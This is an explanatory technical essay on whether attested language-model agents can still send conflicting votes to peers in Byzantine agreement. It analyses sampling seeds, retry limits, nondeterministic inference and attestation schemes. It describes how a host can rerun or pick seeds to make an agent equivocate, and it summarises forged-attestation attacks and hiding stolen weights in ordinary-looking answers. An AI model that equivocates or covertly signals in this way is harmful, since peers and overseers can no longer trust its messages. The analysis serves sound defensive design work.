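# Can an attested language-model agent still send conflicting messages to different peers?

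## What equivocation is, and how a language model produces a message

In distributed computing, equivocation means sending different messages to different peers when the protocol requires the same message to all. The field studies separate computers that must act as one system while connected only by a network, and much of its theory concerns groups in which some members misbehave. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport described a faulty processor that gives one value to one machine and another value to the rest. *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution* (Madsen, 2023) traces the term "equivocation" to a 2007 paper on attested append-only memory, a small trusted log that stops a machine from equivocating.

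Groups of AI agents now face the same problem. An agent here is a program that lets a large language model read text, choose actions and, often, send messages to other agents. Researchers have begun to apply Byzantine fault tolerance to such groups, which means designing systems that keep working when some members deviate arbitrarily from the protocol. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) already treats this work as a literature of its own. Hardware can prove to a remote party which model and program an agent runs. It is not obvious that this proof also rules out equivocation, because a language model can give two different answers to the same question even when nobody has tampered with it.

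### One vote, three recipients

Four agents, A, B, C and D, decide together whether to release a payment. In round 7 of their protocol, A must send the same vote, approve or reject, to B, C and D. A's peers hold hardware-backed proof of which model weights and code A runs. A's model approves with probability 0.9 and rejects with probability 0.1, given the context all four agents share. If A sends an approval to B and a rejection to C, it has equivocated.

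Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, gave the idea a formal shape in 2012. On their definition, a process equivocates if it sends different messages to different replicas in the same round although the protocol told it to send the same one. They define the remedy as well. Each message m from a process p comes with a key k, a natural number, and non-equivocation is the guarantee that

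valid_p(k, m) ∧ valid_p(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′.

The key identifies a slot, which is a numbered place in the protocol such as "vote, round 7". The guarantee is that no two different messages from A can both pass as valid for the same slot. If B and C hold opposite votes from A for that slot, A has equivocated, whether someone planned the conflict or a random draw produced it.

A consistent lie is a different fault from equivocation. Suppose the supplier has told A that the invoice is a duplicate, but A votes to approve it anyway and assures all three peers that the supplier confirmed the bill. B, C and D now share a false belief, but they can still agree on what A said. Non-equivocation does not prevent this because, as Madsen points out, it leaves a faulty sender free to choose any message. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, by Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, calls one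 large class of such messages "evasion". A participant commits evasion when it sends something that it could not have sent given what it had received. The paper distinguishes this from equivocation, which means making conflicting statements.

If A sends its approval to B and C but nothing to D, the formula above still holds, because no second vote exists. But D is worse off than B and C, and on a network with no limit on delays, it cannot tell a withheld vote from a slow one. Madsen and Søren Debois therefore distinguish a strong guarantee, under which a sender reaches everybody or nobody, from a weak one, under which the sender may pick its recipients but may not vary the message. Clement and colleagues' definition requires only the weak guarantee. A trusted component at the sender's end can offer no more than that, since the sender can always decline to pass the signed message on. *SoK*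 (2026), a survey of the blockchain consensus protocol Tendermint, likewise notes that such a component stops a faulty validator (a machine that votes on blocks) from equivocating but does not make it correct, since the validator can still delay or withhold its votes.

Two different messages do not always conflict. In round 6, A may ask B for the invoice and C for the exchange rate, and these requests are compatible. *SoK* notes that an action is a deviation only if it breaks a rule of the protocol. A can therefore be accused of sending conflicting votes in round 7 only if a rule already required it to send the same vote to all three peers.

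Preventing equivocation can reduce the number of participants a group needs. In an asynchronous network, where messages may take arbitrarily long, n participants can reach agreement despite f Byzantine members only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Clement and colleagues showed that 2f + 1 can suffice with both non-equivocation and transferable authentication. Transferable authentication is proof of authorship that stays checkable when someone forwards the message, such as a digital signature. A group with one Byzantine member could then need only three agents instead of four. This saving does not extend to every kind of agreement. Ben-David and Nayak (2021) point out in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* that if only the inputs of correct participants count as valid outcomes, an asynchronous group needs n ≥ 3f + 1 even with trusted hardware. The four-member payment group could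 in principle survive one equivocator without special hardware if it ran a full Byzantine agreement protocol, but simply counting votes as they arrive would not give it that protection.

### From context to message

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It starts from the context, which is all the text it reads before answering: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), messages from peers, stored memory and the results of any tools it has called. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart step by step. From the context and its weights, the numbers fixed in training, the model computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

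p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the temperature, which controls how far the choice departs from the most likely token. If A's whole vote is one token, with probabilities of 0.9 for approval and 0.1 for rejection at T = 1, the odds of approval are 9 to 1. At T = 0.5 the same scores give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.988, and at T = 2 they give 3 to 1, or 0.75. Software that offers a temperature of zero usually skips the formula and always takes the top-scoring token, so A would always approve given this context.

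At any higher temperature, the program has to sample a token. The simplest method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, generates a number u in that interval, and picks the token whose part contains u. If "approve" covers the part from 0 to 0.9, then u = 0.37 yields "approve" and u = 0.94 yields "reject". The program appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation for the next one, so one different token early on can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent for which a difference of a few tokens determines whether it looks up an order or escalates the case to a human.

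These draws are random only in appearance. They come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series of draws. Most current serving software replaces the interval by a faster method, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe: it adds seed-derived noise, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and takes the highest total. The seed settles the outcome there too. One can therefore write the message as

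m = F(w, x, s),

where w stands for the weights, x for the context, s for the seed, and F for the program that runs the model and draws the tokens. Hydari and Iqbal reach the same result in their own notation: once all the inputs and the state of the generator are fixed, the output is a deterministic function of them.

The equation assumes that the arithmetic repeats exactly, and on shared servers it often does not. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model on a single prompt, with no random draws, produced 80 different outputs. The noise is small, though. When Karvonen and colleagues gave two parties the same seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service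 built for exact repetition, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched bit for bit, while changing the chip type shifted the scores by about one part in ten million.

A shift of that size is very unlikely to change a one-token vote. It moves the boundary at 0.9 by about a hundred-millionth, and the vote flips only if the random draw lands between the old and new boundaries. A vote that follows thousands of tokens of written reasoning is more likely to change, because any one of those tokens could come out differently. The equation m = F(w, x, s) is exact on fixed hardware with suitable software, and a close approximation elsewhere.

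### What attestation fixes

The host is whoever operates the machine that A runs on and controls A's inputs, restarts and network traffic. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the host cannot read or alter. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code and data the TEE loaded. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's reference architecture for attestation, describes how a distant peer uses this statement to decide whether to consider the machine trustworthy.

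A's TEE loads the weights and code before round 7 begins, so attesting them fixes w and F but not x or s. The context x arrives later, through a network and disk that the host controls, and much of it cannot be known in advance because the agent responds to new input. The seed s may be set in each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a widely used serving program that accepts a seed this way. If the TEE instead drew its own seed, out of the host's reach, the host could not choose s, but s could still differ between calls.

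Operators can fix part of the model's input x in advance. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the model, the tools and a cryptographic fingerprint of the system prompt against approved versions before it lets the agent run. The peers' messages, the memory and the tool results can still vary.

So B and C can each successfully verify A's attestation and still receive opposite votes from it. This can happen if A runs twice on the same context with different seeds, and F(w, x, s₁) is an approval while F(w, x, s₂) is a rejection. It can also happen if the host gives A a different context for each recipient. In both cases, the votes are genuine outputs of the attested program and neither looks wrong on its own, so B and C can detect the conflict only by comparing what they received.

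Views differ on how worrying this is. One view is that attestation is enough, because the peers know that A runs honest code, and honest code computes one vote and sends it to everybody. The opposing view is that an attested agent can still equivocate if its sampling is random, if its prompts differ by recipient, or if the host runs several copies of it or restarts it from an old saved state.

The remaining view is that equivocation can be prevented by binding each message to the right things, but its adherents disagree about what those are. Some would add only a trusted counter, a small protected component that signs each message with a number it never uses twice, so that at most one vote can carry the number for round 7. Others would also bind A to its seed and to the complete record of its inputs, so that B, C and D can recompute F(w, x, s) themselves and check that the vote they received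 is the one A had to send.

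## The case that an attested agent can be trusted not to equivocate

The view that attestation is enough rests on an older idea from fault-tolerance research, the hybrid fault model, in which each participant has an ordinary part that may fail in any way and a trusted part that may stop working but never misbehaves. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) assumes that an attacker can crash the trusted component or interfere with its communications but cannot reach its internal state, so the component "will follow its programming" (BFT is short for Byzantine fault tolerance). This assumption allows the smaller group of 2f + 1 members, which *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) notes is no more than a system needs if machines only ever crash.

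Three agents can be enough for the payment group, instead of four, if none of them can equivocate. With four agents, each waits for three matching votes before it acts. Any two sets of three share at least two agents, and at least one of those is honest and does not vote both ways, so B and C cannot act on opposite decisions. With three agents, each can wait for only two votes, since the third agent may be down, and two such sets may have only A in common. If A sends an approval to B, who also favours approval, and a rejection to C, who favours rejection, then B releases the payment while C blocks it. This cannot happen if A has to send the same vote to both.

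An attested agent looks like a very large trusted component. The host can switch A off or cut its network connection, but cannot change its weights or code without changing the attestation. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) describes the equivalent for ordinary software, in which a whole crash-tolerant protocol, such as Raft or Paxos, runs inside TEEs and 2f + 1 nodes are again enough. The paper calls the resulting amount of trusted code undesirable for security. Someone who trusts attested agents accepts that drawback and puts the model inside the trusted boundary as well. On this view, A can stop sending messages but cannot send conflicting ones to different peers.

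### What a peer checks

Suppose that before round 7, B wants to know what program A is running. When A's machine loads the program into the TEE, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. This hash is called the measurement. B then sends a nonce, a random number that B has not used before, and the hardware signs a report containing both the measurement and the nonce.

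B now makes the three checks listed in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). The signature must trace back through a chain of certificates to the processor's maker. The measurement must match a reference value that B trusts. The nonce must be fresh, or the host could be replaying an old report. If A's code is public, B can compute the reference value itself (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*).

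So far B has learned about a program but not about its vote. To connect the two, the program can add its own data to the signed report, either a key or a hash of the output. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs agents inside AMD and Nvidia's protected hardware and uses a key. Omega's report includes the hash of a fresh public key, so a user who has verified the report once can set up an encrypted channel and know which platform is at the other end. Adding a hash of the output instead requires a new report for every response.

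Both options are fast enough for A to attest every vote. Jin and colleagues measured about 98 milliseconds to generate a report and 5 to verify it. In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6, but the platform can reuse those results, and attesting each new input and output added only about 200 milliseconds.

B and C send A different nonces, so A's hardware issues two genuine reports. Each shows that the right program was running recently, but not how many votes it has produced.

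### When the argument goes through

Whether attestation rules out equivocation depends on what the attested program does. Here is a program for A that would justify its peers' trust:

1. When a request to vote in some round arrives, look up that round in a table kept inside the TEE.
2. If the table already holds a vote, return that vote.
3. Otherwise run the model once, store the vote in the table, sign the round number and the vote together with a key that never leaves the TEE, and send the result to B, C and D.

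Suppose B and C both hold correctly signed votes from A for round 7. Only the measured program has A's signing key. It signs only the vote recorded in the table for that round, and it writes that entry only once, so the two votes are the same. This is non-equivocation as Clement and colleagues define it, with the round number as the key.

The code around the model allows only one vote per round, so sampling temperature does not affect whether A can equivocate. A model that approves with probability 0.9 may happen to reject, but then every peer receives the same rejection. A host that tampers with the context can influence the vote, perhaps decisively, but cannot obtain a second one. This guarantee does not depend on the weights and would hold even if a coin toss replaced the model. Attesting the weights gives the peers some evidence of how good A's votes are likely to be.

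The conditions for this argument are close to ones that designers of hybrid systems already use. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) sets out three principles for a trustworthy component. The first, interposition, requires the component to control all access to every resource its guarantee depends on. For A, this means that every valid vote must pass through the table. If the operator keeps a second copy of the signing key, or if the peers accept anything that arrives from A's machine over an encrypted connection, votes can bypass the table and it no longer protects the peers.

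Shielding, the second principle, requires isolating the component from outside attack, including attack through its own interface. A language model is hard to shield because its interface accepts text, and text can redirect it. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a malicious document can change which tools an agent calls without affecting any authentication check. A table lookup doesn't have this weakness, as long as the model cannot write to the table or call the signing function a second time.

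The third principle is validation, which means someone must establish that the component is worth trusting. Nobody can review billions of weights the way people can review a few hundred lines of code. So the analogy with a trusted component holds for the small program around the model, but much less well for the agent as a whole.

The table also has to persist. If the host can restart A from a state saved before round 7, or run a second A with its own table, the proof above fails because it relies on A writing that entry only once.

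A host could instead serve the same weights with a program that accepts any prompt and returns the model's output. The host submits the round 7 context, receives an approval and forwards it to B. It then resubmits the context until it receives a rejection, which takes ten attempts on average if the probability of rejection is 0.1, and forwards that to C. Both answers carry valid attestations, and the program has run exactly as its measured code specifies. That code treats "round 7" as ordinary prompt text and has no rule limiting each round to one answer.

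So the claim that honest code computes one vote and sends it to everybody is about a particular program. Attestation lets B confirm that A runs that program, but only if B, or someone B trusts, has read the code behind the hash.

### What recent schemes sign

Recent proposals for attesting AI services differ in what they sign, and none of the three below was designed to enforce one statement per slot.

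Proof-of-Guardrail, a system by Jin and colleagues, lets a developer prove that a guardrail ran. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The developer then loads the agent as a secret input, because its system prompt and other details may be proprietary. For each request x and response r, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with Hash(x, r), or with Hash(r) alone if the response doesn't need to be tied to the request.

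This suits its purpose but does not prevent equivocation. A's operator could load one agent with instructions to approve and obtain a vote to send to B, then load another with instructions to reject and obtain a vote to send to C. The measurement would be the same both times. With Hash(r) alone, C could not tell which question the rejection answered. The measurement also excludes the model's weights, since the experiments called GPT-5.1 through an external service. Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks, which altered the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation or the response. Verification caught every attempt, but requesting a second genuine response alters none of these.

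AEX works at a different boundary, between a hosted model and the client that calls it. A trusted issuer, which need not be a TEE, signs a link between the request the client can see and the output it receives (Guan, 2026). The client can bind the entire request or only certain fields, and it can also bind the absence of a field so that an intermediary cannot add it unnoticed. Guan notes that AEX does not prove which weights produced the output or that there was no hidden prompt. A provider could therefore add an instruction to approve when B calls and to reject when C calls, and both signatures would verify. Binding the full request covers any seed it names, but does not prove that the server used that seed.

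Omega's final report covers far more: the platform, the GPU, the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights, the policies, the user's input, the result and the user's nonce. According to Forough and colleagues, messages between agents also carry the sender's attested identity, a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration. B could then refuse a vote from an agent whose configuration differs from the approved one, which would defeat an attempt to swap one agent for another.

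Omega has a trusted counter, but it protects entries in the agents' stored memory against rollback and does not number their votes. Omega's policies can restrict which peers an agent contacts and cap how often the agent calls a function. Bodea and colleagues use such a cap to stop a tricked agent from buying two guitars instead of one. A cap would not help in round 7, because A has to send three messages and counting them does not reveal whether their contents agree. Omega's tamper-evident log is more useful, since it links each output to its input and context. Someone who reads the log afterwards could find the conflict, but B and C may already have acted.

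| Does the signed evidence cover... | Jin and colleagues: Proof-of-Guardrail | Guan: AEX | Bodea and colleagues: Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt | The user's input, optionally; the agent's own prompt stays private | The visible request, in whole or in part; hidden prompts remain possible | Yes, the agent's prompts and the user's input |
| Seed | No | Only as a field in the request | Not among the listed items |
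| Counter | No | Only for the pieces of one streamed answer | Only for stored memory |
| Recipient | No | No, though the client may add a nonce | No, though policies restrict whom the agent may contact |

Bodea and colleagues also checked Omega's protocol with an automated prover, and the theorem shows the gap precisely. Leaving out the part about secrecy, it states that if a user accepts result d for request r, then a genuine Omega instance in the right configuration did compute d for r at some earlier time:

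accept(r, d) ⇒ there was an earlier execution of r with result d.

Non-equivocation would require something else:

accept(r, d) ∧ accept(r, d′) ⇒ d = d′.

The first statement does not imply the second. If A runs twice on the same request and draws different tokens, each run satisfies the theorem on its own.

Bicakci's design for auditing grant evaluations has the same gap, although it involves no peers. It produces a signed record containing the output, a timestamp, the measurement of the model and scoring rubric, and hashes of the submission and the cleaned-up input. An applicant can verify that the approved model produced this score from this proposal, but the record doesn't show whether the agency ran the evaluation several times and kept the score it preferred.

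### Those who stop short of trust

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) survey about 80 sources on identifying and authenticating agents. They argue that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. This objection is decisive against an attested bare model, but it does not apply to the program with the table, because the peers don't need to predict A's vote, only to know that A has a single vote.

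Otsuka and colleagues' point about uniqueness is harder to answer. An operator can run hundreds of instances of a single agent identity at once, all presenting the same credential, and they mention that this could be used to inflate votes. Tying the credential to a particular TEE makes copying harder, but they note that operators can also replicate TEEs across machines. Each copy would keep its own table and could accurately record a different vote for round 7.

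Forough and colleagues warn that attested identity does not guarantee truthfulness, since a peer may supply misleading context without leaving its approved configuration. This is a good reason not to believe everything A reports, but it mostly concerns lies that A tells consistently to every peer. They also warn that an agent may look correctly attested while it works from an old or replayed record of what it has done, which matters more for equivocation.

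AAM/5C, a more cautious architecture, uses separate mechanisms for authorization and agreement. Goujon (2026) presents it in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* as a conceptual model for letting agents run large corporate systems, and it has no empirical results so far. Agents propose actions and other components authorize them. The model guarantees that every action a checkpoint admits carries a verified authorization, provided that a correct checkpoint stands on every execution path, the keys are intact, and the action carried out is the one that was verified. The first condition is again interposition. But if the rules permit either vote, valid authorizations could exist for both A's approval and A's rejection. Goujon treats consensus among peers as a separate problem, with a partial formal specification and a target of 500 milliseconds.

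Some designers of ordinary replicated systems also keep the larger group of 3f + 1 replicas despite having trusted hardware. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* presents one such protocol, which uses f + 1 trusted counters. Gupta and others argued for keeping 3f + 1 replicas and using trusted components mainly for speed. One of their worries was that in a group of 2f + 1, only f + 1 replicas may have processed a request, and f of those may be Byzantine. A client could then be sure of just one honest reply, when it needs f + 1 matching replies to trust the result. In a paper written to rebut Gupta and others, Bessani and colleagues answer that the same problem can affect protocols without trusted hardware, and that designers can fix it without adding replicas. Both sides use the trusted component for a narrow, specified job, and neither relies on the idea that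 measuring a program makes all its outputs trustworthy.

### Forged attestations

Everything so far assumes that a valid attestation comes from a real TEE. Two attacks disclosed in the autumn of 2025 weakened that assumption. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs, summarizes both. In September, WireTap used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a signing key from a server with Intel's SGX technology in under 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged attestation to join a blockchain's test network and received one of its shared secrets. In October, TEE.fail extended the method to Intel's newer TDX technology and cut the time to about 15 minutes. Its forged report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

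Both attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products, and according to the post, Intel cannot fix the memory encryption with a software update. Bodea and colleagues likewise exclude physical attacks from Omega's protections.

If A's attestation is forged in the payment group, the table of votes may not exist. A would then be fully Byzantine while its peers believed it could only crash. With three agents, two pairs of voters may overlap only in A, so B and C can again reach opposite decisions. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* states that hybrid fault models "collapse as soon as there exists a single Byzantine node", which here means a node whose trusted part misbehaves too.

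Despite these attacks, attestation is still useful if the peers know that the machine is in a large cloud company's data center, where guards and access controls make it hard for a stranger to attach equipment to a server. The peers may not be able to learn this from the attestation itself. According to the post on permissionless TEEs, a TDX attestation from Google's cloud contains no signature tying the machine to Google's premises, and Intel's planned way for operators to vouch for their machines had not yet shipped. The problem is harder if each member of the group hosts its own agent, because the host that attestation was meant to constrain then has physical access to the machine.

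## How sampling randomness yields conflicting messages

Even if A's attestation is genuine and A reads the same context every time, A can send opposite votes to two peers because the seed s in m = F(w, x, s) can vary. This is the simplest reason to treat an attested agent as Byzantine.

### How the seed decides the vote

The seed-derived noise that most serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, add to the scores belongs to a method called the Gumbel-max trick. As Karvonen and colleagues set it out, the program picks

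token = argmax_i (z_i + T · g_i).

Here z_i and T are the score and temperature from the softmax formula, g_i is the noise for token i, and argmax means the token with the largest total. The program can compute each g_i as −ln(−ln u_i), where u_i is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. The results follow the Gumbel distribution. Most lie between −1 and 3, with an occasional larger value.

With Gumbel noise, each token has the highest noisy score with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it. In A's vote, for example, odds of 9 to 1 at T = 1 mean that the score for "approve" exceeds the score for "reject" by ln 9, or about 2.2. A rejects only if the noise on "reject" exceeds the noise on "approve" by more than that. The difference between two independent Gumbel values exceeds c with probability 1/(1 + e^c), which is one in ten for c = ln 9.

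One seed might yield u = 0.37 for "approve" and u = 0.94 for "reject". The noise values are then about 0.0 and 2.8, a difference larger than the gap of 2.2, so "reject" is chosen. Another seed might swap the two u values, and "approve" is then chosen by a wide margin.

SGLang, another popular serving program, uses the same trick in its deterministic mode. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGLang's developers replaced a standard sampling function whose results could change when the server processed several requests together. The new function hashes the seed into Gumbel noise, so the same input and seed give the same sample.

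### Conflicts that nobody planned

A program can avoid sending conflicting votes by computing A's vote once and copying it to all three peers. If it instead calls the model separately for each peer, random sampling can produce different votes. This can also happen after a network fault, if the message to C times out and the program runs the model again instead of resending the old answer. Hydari and Iqbal list retries and timeouts among the ordinary sources of variation in agents.

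Let p_i be the probability that the model produces message i. Two independent draws both produce message i with probability p_i², so they agree on some message with probability Σp_i², and they conflict with probability

1 − Σp_i².

For A's vote, the chance that two peers receive different votes is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. If A draws separately for all three peers, the chance that they do not all receive the same vote is 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 0.27. An agent that samples one answer with 90 percent probability thus equivocates in more than a quarter of rounds. Over ten such rounds, the chance of at least one conflict between even two peers is about 86 percent.

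Having more options makes conflicting messages more likely. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, a customer-support agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Two independent draws disagree 53 percent of the time.

Each p_i in the formula is the probability of a whole vote. If A reasons in writing before it votes, the probability that it approves is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in "approve". The last token may then be almost certain in each run while the vote still varies between runs, because tokens sampled earlier decided the vote.

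These accidents also count toward the number of faults the group can tolerate, which is only one among four members even with a full agreement protocol. Suppose all four agents run the same model and draw a separate sample for each peer. Each then equivocates in 27 percent of rounds, and if their draws are independent, at least two equivocate in about 30 percent of rounds. Even without an attack, those rounds fall outside the protocol's guarantee.

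### A host that picks among the draws

If A's attested program sets no limit on repeats, the host can create a conflict deliberately by rerunning the program until it outputs a rejection to send to C. This takes ten draws on average, and the probability of getting a rejection within 30 draws is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent.

To deceive both peers, the host needs at least one vote of each kind. The chance that r draws include both is 1 − 0.9^r − 0.1^r, the same formula that gives the accidental conflict rate for r peers. Temperature changes the odds:

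| Draws | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 18% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 27% | 56% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 65% | 94% |
| 30 | 31% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A lower temperature slows the host down but does not stop it. At T = 0.5, the host needs 82 draws on average to get a rejection, which still takes little compute when the whole vote is one token. The host can also run many draws at once.

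Both votes are genuine samples from the attested model and carry no trace of the draws the host threw away, so checking either vote more closely does not expose the host. C might become suspicious over many rounds, since a model that rejects one time in ten would reject ten times in a row only once in ten billion. But C would have to know how likely the model was to reject in each of those rounds, and a host that cheats only in round 7 leaves no such pattern.

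### Unbiased randomness and a limit on retries

The host's power comes from discarding draws it dislikes. Having the TEE draw its own seed from a source the host cannot influence makes every draw unbiased but does not remove this power. The table above already assumes unbiased draws, so it does not change.

Another remedy, limiting the number of runs, can fail if the host chooses the seed. Suppose A's program allows three runs in round 7, one for each peer, but takes the seed from the request. If the weights are public, the host can compute the scores once on its own machine and try seeds there until it finds one that gives an approval and one that gives a rejection. It then submits the first seed for B's run and the second for C's. A's log shows only the permitted runs, and the conflict is certain. More generally, *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang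 and colleagues, 2026) shows that whoever controls the random-number source can control the output.

Unbiased randomness and a limit on retries are therefore separate requirements. A strict limit of one run per slot is enough to stop equivocation, even if the host chooses the seed, because there is only one vote to send. Unbiased randomness stops the host from deciding the content of that vote by choosing the seed.

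The limit must also be exactly one run, because a limit of three gives the host a pair of conflicting messages 27 percent of the time. The program with a table of votes meets this requirement as long as the host cannot restart it from an earlier state.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) assumes both requirements but addresses a different threat, in which an attacker who controls a model server smuggles out the weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. The defence logs every input, output and seed, and a separate trusted machine recomputes a random selection of the answers. Anyone who can choose between two acceptable answers can use the choice to send one hidden bit. A host that picks A's vote for each peer uses the same freedom to choose among acceptable answers.

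Rinberg and colleagues therefore assume that a trusted cryptographic generator produces the random numbers, that the numbers are tied to a particular request, and that the attacker can neither choose nor bias them. They also assume that retry budgets are "bounded and auditable", so the attacker cannot keep restarting until a desired draw appears. They require temperature and similar settings to be fixed and attested, since changing them can change which token a given seed selects. They write that the verifier's guarantees "degrade sharply" without trusted randomness.

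One way they suggest to get closer to these conditions is to derive the noise for each token from a secret key, the seed and all the text so far. Rerunning an identical request then produces the same vote, so simple retries don't help the host. But any change to the text produces fresh noise, so in the payment group, a host that can add a harmless space to A's context can keep generating new votes.

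For one of their proofs, Rinberg and colleagues limit how many candidate answers the attacker can search through, and they propose enforcing that limit in practice with a minimum output speed. This makes sense for long answers but would do little for a one-token vote, since 30 draws could easily fit inside any deadline that allows for normal network delays.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) removes the random draw. The noise term T · g_i disappears, so the seed no longer affects the output. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, a host that reruns A 30 times on the same context gets 30 approvals.

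This works well for a short vote if the attested code fixes the temperature and does not let a request override it. It is less suitable if A must reason at length first, because greedy decoding can make a model's text repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note.

Greedy decoding also does not guarantee identical outputs on ordinary servers, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding discards the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

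Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation comes mainly from changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and it affects how the GPU divides up long sums. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. The server as a whole may be deterministic, but a single user cannot see or repeat the other requests.

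This is the source of the 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs that Karvonen and colleagues cite. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times.

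The conflict-rate formula also applies to these runs, and shows that two runs disagree about 1.6 percent of the time at the token where the answers first split. For the complete answers, Σp_i² is at most the largest p_i, which is 0.078, so two runs differ at least 92 percent of the time. Most of those differences are presumably in wording, and many would not change a vote. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

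How much this matters to A depends on how close its decision is. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the gap between the two top-scoring tokens with how much that gap shifts when the GPU type changes. In the common 16-bit format, the typical shift was 0.063. A's one-token vote, at odds of 9 to 1, has a gap of 2.2, about 35 times as large, so a change of GPU type is unlikely to change the vote.

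Long texts are much more likely to contain a flip, because about 1 percent of all tokens had a gap below 0.1. Across three small models and four sets of test problems, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced a different greedy output on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU type, differences in batching alone changed up to 25 percent of outputs. Greater precision makes flips proportionally rarer but never eliminates them, because some tokens are always closer to a tie than the remaining error.

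The host controls the traffic that reaches A, so on a server that batches requests it can rerun a close vote under different loads and keep the result it prefers. This gives the host much less control than choosing the seed freely, but it means that temperature zero alone does not remove the need to limit retries.

### Making the arithmetic repeat

Engineers have since removed much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels responsible, which are small programs that carry out mathematical operations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 26 without them. vLLM now offers a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on the same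 work.

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second across their workloads. The mode also slows every request in the batch, even if only one needs a reproducible answer. Their own system, LLM-42, generates a stretch of tokens in the usual fast way and then recomputes it in a pass of fixed size, in which the additions always follow the same order. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it takes the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

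Mismatches are rare enough for this to work well. When one of eleven running requests needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 for ordinary operation. In the worst workload, with every request marked deterministic, it recomputed about 11 percent of tokens. The payment group could mark only A's votes as deterministic.

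Besides batch size, the state of the cache can also vary. After A answers B, the server may cache its intermediate results for that context and reuse them when A answers C. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this along with several other variations. With a small Gemma model, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang still produced different scores in 1 to 5 of 14 comparisons between a fresh and a cached context. Different scores can lead to a different token, but don't always.

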